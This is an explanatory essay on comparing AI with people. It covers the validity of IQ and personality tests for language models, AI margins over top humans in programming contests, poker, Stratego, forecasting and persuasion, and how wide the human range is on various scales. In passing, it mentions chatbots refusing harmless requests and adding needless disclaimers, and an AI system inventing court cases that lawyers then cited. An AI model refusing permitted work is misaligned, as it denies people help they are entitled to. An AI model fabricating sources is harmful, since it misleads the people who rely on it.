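A test made only of pattern puzzles can indicate a person's abilities in areas it doesn't test, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

AI systems can combine abilities in ways that would be very strange in a person. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes how a psychologist tested ChatGPT in 2023. It scored high on the IQ test but failed a riddle that asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. Newer models have no trouble with riddles like that, but in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 had an IQ of 136, AI models were still far behind people on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

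Ilić and Gignac also tested whether the abilities of language models fall into the same groups as human abilities. They sorted 12 tests, taken by 591 models, into four groups that psychologists use for people: reasoning with unfamiliar problems, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. A statistical model with these four groups failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible.

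The correlations between tests help explain why. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, was supposed to measure reasoning. But it correlated more strongly with WinoGrande, which was classed as a reading test (0.95), than with another reasoning test, made of elementary mathematics problems (0.45).

### Measurement invariance

An AI system's score can be compared with human norms only if the test has measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2026), use the definition that William Meredith published in 1993. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the trait that the test is meant to measure, and g the group a test taker belongs to. The test is invariant if, for every level y of the trait and every group,

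F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of the answers. In other words, if we already know a test taker's ability, finding out that it is an AI system must not change our prediction of its answers.

Researchers often check this with a simpler model in which the score on question i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i.

Here α_i is a starting level, λ_i is the loading (how strongly the score responds to the trait), and ε_i is random error. If the starting levels or loadings differ between two groups, equal scores no longer mean equal ability.

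On a hypothetical test, a person of ability ξ scores 50 + 10ξ points on average, where ξ is measured in human standard deviations from the mean. An AI system of the same ability averages 70 + 10ξ because it was trained on similar questions. A person who scores 80 has an ability of 3, which is an IQ of 145. An AI system that scores 80 has an ability of 1, equivalent to an IQ of 115, but looking up its score in the human norms would still give 145.

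The clearest evidence that invariance fails comes from personality tests. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. On an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, the trait of open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers but only about 6% in GPT-4's. This comparison treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from a population, which Sühr and colleagues acknowledge is disputable.

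Other studies compared models' self-reports with their behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then had the models write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to people moving house and give moral advice. The questionnaire scores didn't match the models' behaviour, and some correlations were negative.

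A questionnaire designed for AI doesn't solve the problem either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 new items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each model described itself consistently, but the average correlation between these descriptions and human ratings of its behaviour was only 0.09.

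These results don't carry over directly to ability tests, because a model can call itself cautious without being cautious, whereas solving a new puzzle without help shows that it can solve that puzzle. Its score may still be misleading as a measure of general reasoning, but there is less evidence on that question. The failure of the four human ability groups to fit AI scores is only indirect evidence against invariance, because Ilić and Gignac had no people in their sample and decided themselves which ability each test measured. Sühr and colleagues also cite findings that language models do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, and that changing the order of the answer options can change their scores. A direct way to check invariance would be to give the same ability questions to many people and many AI systems, then compare the starting levels and loadings.

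### A general factor among language models

The best argument for something like an IQ for AI is that language models' scores on different tests are even more strongly correlated than people's. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 for models. Psychologists summarize such correlations in people with a general factor, called g, and the same calculation works for models. It gives each person or model a single number that accounts for as much as possible of what the tests have in common.

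| Test takers | Tests | Share of variation explained by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| People, typical result | varies | 40–50% |
| 591 models, Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 10 | 75% |
| 19 models, Krakauer | 5 | 90% |

The third row comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and the last from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The studies used somewhat different methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Earlier results were less uniform. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

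A strong general factor can arise without any general intelligence. If we tested children aged 4 to 14, their vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would all be correlated, because all three increase with age. Release date and size could produce similar correlations among AI models. Companies also train their models on similar data and try to improve on the same benchmarks, which could make scores correlate too.

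After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor still explained 77% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model's network), so size explains only about 29% of the differences in general ability. But the number of parameters doesn't include the amount of training data, and Sühr and colleagues suggest that the factor might mostly reflect the total computing power used in training.

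The factor may also be weakening. In four benchmarks that Krakauer tracked, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% after the first reasoning models appeared. However, these groups contain only eight, seven and four models, and with four models, a figure of 64% could easily arise by chance.

### What the factor can be used for

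A general factor justifies ranking language models by a single overall score and using that score to predict a model's results on similar benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac estimate that such a score would be highly reliable. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing and so add little to each other.

The factor doesn't show that one underlying capacity causes the good scores. Psychologists have argued about this in people for more than a century. Charles Spearman, who discovered the pattern in 1904, thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied with another explanation that also fits the correlations, which is that each test draws on many small skills and scores correlate because the tests share some of them.

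The general factor also doesn't show where models stand relative to people. Adding 20 percentage points to every model's score on every test would leave all the correlations unchanged, so the same factor could come from models far below people or far above them. To compare models with people, we would still need a test that both had taken and that was invariant between them.

IQ's practical predictions don't automatically carry over to AI either. Psychologists value IQ partly because studies that followed people found that it predicts results at school and at work. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI's success on the American bar exam attracted wide attention, while a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had invented. Passing the exam is decent evidence that a person won't invent cases, but nobody had shown that the same is true of an AI system.

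Russell Warne, a psychologist and chief scientist at Riot IQ, goes further, arguing that a machine's IQ has no psychological meaning because its performance reflects optimization instead of understanding (Warne, 2025). I find the measurement objections more convincing, because they hold whether or not AI systems understand anything. They also don't rule out using the questions themselves. If TrackingAI gave every new model the same unpublished puzzles in the same format, the number of right answers would show whether models were improving at such puzzles, until they solved them all.

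## Outside board games, where have AI systems passed the best people, and by how much?

Direct contests between AI systems and the best people don't need the norms behind IQ scores, which may not apply to machines, because judges score both sides on the same task in the same way. AI systems have faced strong human opponents in programming, poker, Stratego, forecasting and persuasion, and their leads vary widely. In 2026 an AI system solved programming problems that no finalist at a world championship could solve, while the best AI forecasters were roughly level with the best people.

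### Programming contests

At the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, each team of three had one computer and five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. According to VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*, the system had the same time limit and judging as the teams. It solved 11 problems on its first submission and the hardest one on its ninth. ICPC breaks ties by time and adds 20 minutes for each wrong submission on a solved problem, so if a human team had also solved all 12, those eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes to the system's time in the tie-break.

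The lead of one problem is only a lower bound, since the AI had solved all twelve problems. In school mathematics, a perfect score may not show any lead over the best contestants. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, said that their models scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) notes that seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores.

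AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds an annual final for some of the world's best programmers. OpenAI sponsored the July 2026 final and entered an AI system in an exhibition match against the finalists. In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system had no internet access but used extra computing power during the contest. It scored 1.9 times as many points as the best person, which is a lower bound on its lead because it presumably earned every available point.

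The order of difficulty differed for the system and the finalists. None of the 12 finalists solved problem C in seven hours, while the system solved it early. Problem D took the system about three hours, yet at least one finalist solved it. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on which problems the organizers choose.

Contest sites such as Codeforces rate programmers with Elo-type formulas, based on who finishes ahead of whom. If a system finished ahead of 12 finalists once and the 12 comparisons were independent, the result would show a lead of at least about 220 points with 95% confidence. The comparisons are not independent, because an unusually strong performance by the system improves all 12 results, so the contest supports a weaker bound.

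AtCoder's heuristic division is better for measuring a margin, because contestants try to get the highest score they can on an open-ended task. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat OpenAI's model over ten hours. In 2026 the organizers picked a problem meant to suit people, and OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak told Understanding AI (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026) that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score. This estimate expresses the lead in human working time, but it is one expert's guess, and he stressed that the number was hard to predict.

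The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, gives a margin without a perfect score. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran a specially trained version of Nvidia's Nemotron model during the August 2026 contest.

| IOI 2026 | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Nemotron system | 535.4 |
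| Best contestant | 498.27 |
| Gold medal threshold | 361.12 |

The system scored 37 points more than the winning student, a much smaller gap than the 137 points between that student and the gold medal threshold, which roughly one contestant in twelve reaches. The IOI didn't supervise the run, and the result is not part of the official rankings.

The students and the system could each submit up to 50 solutions per problem, but no student can write as many programs as the system did. In each of up to five rounds, it generated up to 200 programs, submitted ten, and used the scores to improve the next batch. Ficek and colleagues tested this procedure on the 2025 problems with a more general version of the model, which averaged 304 points with one attempt per problem and 502 after five rounds. The system's 37-point lead in 2026 would probably have disappeared if it had been allowed only one attempt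 per problem.

### Poker and Stratego

Chess and Go players see the whole position. In poker and Stratego, each player has information that the other lacks, so good players have to bluff and vary their choices. Luck also decides more games, which makes a lead harder to measure.

Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in *Science* in 2019, played 10,000 hands of six-player Texas hold'em against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker, facing five of them at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths even after a statistical correction for luck. Pluribus was very probably better than its opponents, but the 95% range for its lead runs from about −1 to 97 thousandths. Halving that uncertainty would have taken 40,000 hands.

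Stratego took longer than poker. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and can't see the type of an opposing piece until it fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a Texas hold'em player. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached third place among the human players on an online platform in 2022, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

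In 2025, a program called Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, drew four and lost one, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). That is 85% of the points, which corresponds to a gap of about 300 Elo points. If the games were independent, the 95% range for the gap is roughly 170 to 620.

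The games were spread over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he had time to look for a weakness and could exploit it repeatedly. He also earned extra money for every win and draw. Still, twenty games are a much weaker test than the millions of training steps researchers used to find KataGo's blind spot in Go. At the world championship that summer, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

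An Elo gap of 300 probably represents a larger difference in skill in Stratego than in chess. Strong play in Stratego requires taking risks, so even a much better player loses some games, and one former championship finalist says the margins between top players are razor thin. Luck matters more in Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with eight pieces a side. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The statistical significance that Sokota and colleagues report for these results corresponds to winning about 65% of the games, if few were drawn, which is a gap of only about 110 Elo points.

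Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train, while earlier industrial attempts at Stratego had spent millions on computation without beating the best players.

### Forecasting

Forecasters give probabilities for events such as elections or new laws and receive scores once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

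The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February 2026 that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

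A single tournament is weak evidence of the size of a lead. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 80% has 0.22, which is worse. But the 80% forecast still scores better whenever the event happens. It takes about 320 independent questions of this kind before the expected lead is as large as the margin of error. If several good AI systems enter, one of them can also win by luck even if none is better than the best person.

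ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), this means the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, considers the tournaments closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions but probably remain behind top superforecasters on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

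A natural way to measure a large lead in forecasting is by how much further ahead the better forecaster can look with the same accuracy. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. An AI system as far above the superforecasters as they are above ordinary forecasters would match their 300-day accuracy at 1,500 days, or about four years. No results so far suggest a lead of that size.

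AI's clearest advantage is in speed and cost. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model can do a week of its author's research in half an hour, while a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. The best human forecasters also use AI to find information, so an AI that ties with them has matched people who already have AI's help.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The effect of a conversation is the change in agreement it produced, compared with a chat about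 an unrelated topic.

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuaders | Effect in points | Lead of AI in points | AI's effect divided by theirs |
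|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap slightly, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

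Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect, which brings the comparison closer to the best human than a group average does. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, four points below the AI average. The method pulls extreme results towards the group average, which is sensible with only about 20 conversations per person but could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, fewer than chance would produce if every persuader's true effect equalled that average.

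Almost all of the lead came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it tied exactly with the coached debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all groups the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. The experiment somewhat exaggerated the AI's speed advantage, because people couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

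The lead was larger when money was involved. In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A chat with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, about 3.2 times the 6.6 pence increase from a chat with a canvasser. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference of 14.7 pence is much better established.

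Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The experiments also didn't include face-to-face conversation, or experienced negotiators and politicians, who may be better persuaders than debaters or canvassers.

### Professional work judged blind

The donation experiment is a blind test of one kind of paid work, while GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering. A professional in the occupation and an AI model each complete the same task, and other professionals compare the two results without knowing which is which. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience.

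In the first results, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2, and later models have probably done better. These figures count ties as successes, so they overstate the lead. If 20 of those 71 percentage points were ties, counting each tie as half a win would give an expected score of 61%, equivalent to a lead of about 80 Elo points.

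Like METR's contractors, these experts are experienced professionals rather than the best in their fields, so even a much higher percentage would not show that a model had passed the best human. To test that, the organizers would have to recruit people each profession recognizes as its best.

### How the margins compare

Programming contests most resemble chess, because the problems have checkable answers and the best people now lose by a wide margin. According to Understanding AI, the 2026 AtCoder final was probably the last in which people had a realistic chance. The IOI result was much closer, but it came from a different system than OpenAI's, so the two contests don't measure the same lead.

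Stratego AI is about as far ahead of the best people as chess engines were in 2005, when Hydra beat Michael Adams by 5.5 points to 0.5. The best human player still wins or draws occasionally, but would rarely do so if the AI gained another few hundred Elo points. In forecasting, AI systems seem closer to where chess engines were in 2002 and 2003, when their matches against champions ended in draws.

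AI's lead in persuasion is harder to judge, because four or five points on a 100-point scale is a small difference in one conversation but a large one across a campaign. The margins of error that Hackenburg and colleagues report suggest that individual conversations vary by roughly 20 points around their average. With that much variation, AI would move someone further than an elite debater in only about 56% of conversations, equivalent to an Elo gap of about 40. But over 1,000 conversations each, AI's average would almost certainly be higher. An AI system can hold all 1,000 at once, while the debater would need about 230 hours.

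## How much of each scale do human beings occupy?

How much of the chess scale human beings occupy depends on the unit. Chess engines lead Carlsen by roughly 600 to 900 rating points, while Carlsen leads a beginner by about 2,100, so in rating points people differ from each other more than the engines differ from the best of them. This seems to contradict a well-known claim about advanced AI, that the differences between people are tiny compared with the differences between possible minds. In a different unit, however, the same engines lead Carlsen by more than he leads the beginner.

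### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, illustrated the claim with a diagram in his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein stand close together near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. He argues from the design of brains, since Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts with minor genetic differences, and a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

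Nick Bostrom adopted the idea in *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarizes his claim that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than that between Einstein and a superintelligence. In a TED talk quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *what happens when our computers get smarter than we are*, Bostrom also said that AI would take many years of hard work to reach the village idiot's level and would pass the physicist Ed Witten moments later.

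The conclusion about speed doesn't follow from the similarity of human brains. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of nearly identical rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A broken car can be fixed in an afternoon because almost all the design work is already done. Someone whose first home-made car has just reached two miles an hour still has most of that work ahead. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, a large difference in ability between two people is likewise weak evidence of how hard it is to build a mind at either level.

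The claim about how much room there is above people is easier to check. On any scale that measures both humans and AI, we can divide the distance from a beginner to the best human by AI's lead over the best human. If the claim is right, this ratio should eventually fall well below one. A ratio above one today doesn't refute the claim, because AI's current lead may not be the largest a machine can reach.

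### Chess and Go

The research group AI Impacts has studied the human range on several tasks. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800, 2,082 points below Carlsen's peak. That range is 2.3 to 3.5 times an engine lead of 600 to 900 points.

*Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* puts a street hustler at 1,800, a master at 2,200 or above, and Stockfish 17 at 3,640. Stockfish is 758 points ahead of Carlsen, who is 682 points ahead of a player who has just qualified as a master.

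The lower end of the human span is partly a convention. For example, FIDE's rating adjustment in March 2024 narrowed the gap between Carlsen and players rated 1,000 by 400 points.

In Go, the ratio is much higher. The ranks in Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, run from 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan, with professional ranks above. That makes 36 steps from 30 kyu to 7 dan, each worth about one stone. If KataGo is two stones ahead of Shin Jin-seo, the ratio is at least 18, without counting the distance from strong amateurs to Shin. If it is four stones ahead, the ratio is still at least 9.

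Counting in stones probably exaggerates the human span, because beginners make such large mistakes that one stone has little effect on who wins. If a stone is worth 100 rating points on average among amateurs and 370 between Shin and KataGo, the human span is at least 3,600 points and KataGo's lead is 740, a ratio of about 5.

### The same players in other units

Take a beginner rated 800, Carlsen at 2,882 and an engine 750 points above him. The Elo formula gives the following distances between them.

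| Measure | Beginner to Carlsen | Carlsen to engine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points | 2,082 | 750 | 2.8 |
| Expected score against a beginner, in percentage points | 50 | 0.0006 | 80,000 |
| Expected score against Carlsen, in percentage points | 50 | 48.7 | 1.0 |
| Expected score against the engine, in percentage points | 1.3 | 48.7 | 0.03 |
| Points won for each point lost to a beginner | 160,000 | 11.9 million | 0.01 |

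Nobody has tested the formula at gaps of 2,000 points, so the extreme values are only illustrative. But the ratio ranges from 80,000 to 0.01 even though the three players' expected results against each other stay the same. A beginner can't tell from losing to Carlsen and the engine which is stronger, and the engine easily beats both Carlsen and the beginner. In the last row, Carlsen has covered only about 1% of the distance from the beginner to the engine.

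Rating points are the natural unit for predicting games, but they don't tell us how much harder it is to build the stronger player.

Computing power comes closer to measuring that difficulty. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 at full speed was rated 420 points above Carlsen's peak, and halving its computing power 7.5 times removed that lead. Another 4.5 halvings brought it down to 1,903. If each further halving lowered its rating by 335 points, as the last one did, it would reach 800 after 3.3 more. The human span, from 800 to Carlsen's peak, would then be 7.8 doublings, about the same as the engine's lead, although in rating points it is five times as large. Measured in positions examined per move instead of doublings, the human span is only about 0.005 times the engine's lead.

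Comparisons with animals have the same problem. Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) uses the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to person by ratio (fivefold versus threefold) but smaller by subtraction (2 versus 5).

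Humans clearly occupy a narrow range on some scales. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, one reader suggested the "sentience quotient", a logarithmic scale of information processing that puts every human near 13 and leaves room for a superintelligence up to 50. Another reader objected that processing information isn't the same as intelligence.

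### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts also recorded how many years AI took to get from beginner level to the level of the best people, or as near to it as the data allowed.

| Task | Beginner level | Top level | Years | Evidence for the top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | a rating above every human's |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 | six draws with the world champion |
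| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | a win over the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 | a win over a strong professional |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | fewer errors than a trained person |

The starting dates are the weaker part of the data. For chess, AI Impacts took the starting date from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to have given a source for it. The end date is the year the SSDF's list gave the engine Rybka 1.2 a rating of 2,902. AI Impacts didn't use Deep Blue's win in 1997, because winning one match doesn't show that a machine is the stronger player overall.

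AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* measures the period from a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 to Chinook, which drew six games with Marion Tinsley before he withdrew because of illness. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) takes its starting date from private conversations with people who write programs that play the video game. The professional who lost to a program in 2018 had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings, so AI may have taken longer to reach the level of the best human.

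AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) bases its human levels on very few people. Five people, some of them friends of the researchers, labelled photographs and got a median of 81% right. The better of two trained annotators got 94.9%. Few people practise this task seriously, so nobody knows how well a talented person who did could score, and the true human range may be much wider.

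Critics of the narrow-range claim cite cases where AI took a long time to cross the human range, as *Discussion: how broad is the human cognitive spectrum* does. Alexander had used Go to support the claim, because programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating Lee Sedol within six months. He changed his mind after seeing AI Impacts' records, which cover a longer period. In 1997, the best program, Handtalk, needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old.

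### Does a long crossing mean a long distance?

AI systems take a long time to cross the human range if the range is wide or progress is slow. Chess engines gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. On the SSDF's list, they then gained about 47 a year until July 2020, when the best engine had a rating of 3,558. Progress in rating points was about as fast above the human range as within it, so the crossing took a long time because the human range is wide when measured in those points.

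The speed of progress depended heavily on hardware. The leading chess computer of 1984 had a rating of 1,631 and a 4 MHz processor, while the program that passed human level on the same list in 2005 ran at 1,200 MHz. At the historical rate of 73 points per doubling of computing power, crossing the human range takes about 28 doublings, or one every 21 months over 49 years. If computing power doubled every six months, it would take 14 years. More programmers could also have shortened the time, since much of the engines' progress came from better software.

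AI can take many years to close a small gap with human specialists, as it did in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that specialists identify from photographs. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, found that the first program, in 1996, detected 88% of cases, compared with 82% for the average specialist. But it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, compared with the specialists' 95%. No program roughly matched the specialists on both measures until 2016. Johnson describes this as about ten years, but 1996 and 2016 are twenty years apart.

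The ImageNet crossing was fast partly because it coincided with the arrival of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Progress on ImageNet also looks different depending on the unit. Accuracy seems to level off as it approaches 100%, but *performance trends in ai* (2017) notes that the logarithm of the error rate improved at a roughly steady pace from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

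We could also time a single training run instead of a whole field. DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours by playing itself. This measure comes much closer to what Bostrom described, but it leaves out the decades of research that produced the method.

Language models have crossed parts of the human range faster than the game programs did. On the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, GPT-3.5 scored at the 25th percentile in the mathematics section and the 63rd in the verbal section. GPT-4, released a few months later in March 2023, scored at the 80th and 99th percentiles, according to OpenAI figures that Skeptic cites. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

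AI's progress through the human range looks slower on a broader measure, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's ability scale. The average person and the top performer are 4 units apart on this scale, and the leading models have typically gained 0.55 units a year. At that rate, models take about seven years to get from the average person's level to the top performer's, though the top performer's position is very uncertain. Yudkowsky has conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He didn't withdraw his claim that there is far more room above Einstein, which we can't test by timing how long AI takes to cross the human range.

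### People, rules and tasks

A rating list includes only people who chose to compete, so it leaves out most of the lower end of the human range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions a session of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the contestants scored zero and one contestant scored 100. Nearly everyone who didn't enter would presumably have scored zero too.

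The range that remains depends on practice as well as ability. Carlsen has studied chess since childhood and a beginner has not, so the 2,082 points between them don't measure a difference in ability alone. AI can also widen the range by helping the best players improve, as it apparently did in Go. Bilalić and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and suggest that AI has improved human performance.

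Comparing how fast people and animals learn a new task reduces the effect of earlier practice. A contributor to the discussion of the human spectrum cites a 1960s experiment in which the subject had to pick the odd object out of a group.

| Learners | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 760 |
| Fastest human group | 138 |

The children needed 622 more trials than the fastest people and 710 fewer than the monkeys, so the gap among humans is slightly smaller than the gap between the children and the monkeys. As a ratio, the human gap is larger, since the fastest people learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. Age explains some of the difference among humans, and these figures come from a single old study.

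Another contributor cites the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1935 compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with a true zero, including running. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. His comparison is good evidence that people are much alike in such abilities, but it leaves out champions and doesn't show how much better a machine could be.

The rules of a game also limit how far ahead anyone can get. Researchers solved draughts in 2007, finding a way to play that never loses from the starting position. Even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a program that plays this way. Estimates put the rating of perfect chess play between 3,570 and 4,000, which would mean that people cover 65 to 75% of the range from beginner to perfection. In Go, the figure is above 90% if Shin is about three stones short of perfect play. These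 high ratios may therefore reflect the limits of the games more than the limits of intelligence.

The choice of tasks is probably the largest distortion. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that people hold contests against computers only where both sides have a chance, so nobody holds contests in filling in spreadsheets. Mental arithmetic is another such case. Suppose an ordinary person takes a minute to multiply two numbers, a prodigy takes a second, and a computer does a billion multiplications a second. The prodigy is 60 times as fast as the ordinary person, and the computer is a billion times as fast as the prodigy. Even on a logarithmic scale, the gap between the computer and the prodigy is about five times the gap between the prodigy and the ordinary person.

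## What does a rating gap say about who wins?

A rating gap predicts how many points each player will average per game when the two meet on equal terms. If an engine leads Carlsen by 750 rating points, he should score about 1.3 points in 100 games. We need more information to work out how often each side loses, who wins a long match, or what happens when one side has ten times the resources.

### Draws and match length

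An expected score of 75% corresponds to a gap of 191 points. That score can mean that the stronger player wins three-quarters of the games and loses the rest. It can also mean that the stronger player wins half the games and draws the rest, so the weaker player never wins. The Elo formula gives the same gap in both cases, but they lead to different results over 11 independent games.

| Over 11 games | 75% wins, 25% losses | 50% wins, 50% draws |
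|---|---|---|
| Stronger player wins the match | 96.6% | 99.95% |
| Stronger player gets through without a loss | 4.2% | 100% |

The second row applies if the weaker side needs to win only once. With no draws, a 191-point favourite would almost certainly lose at least one game.

In an ordinary match, more games help the stronger side. A player who wins 60% of games, with no draws, has about a 75% chance of winning a best-of-11 match, which is the chance of winning at least six games if all 11 were played.

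| Chance of winning one game | Rating gap | Best of 11 | Best of 101 |
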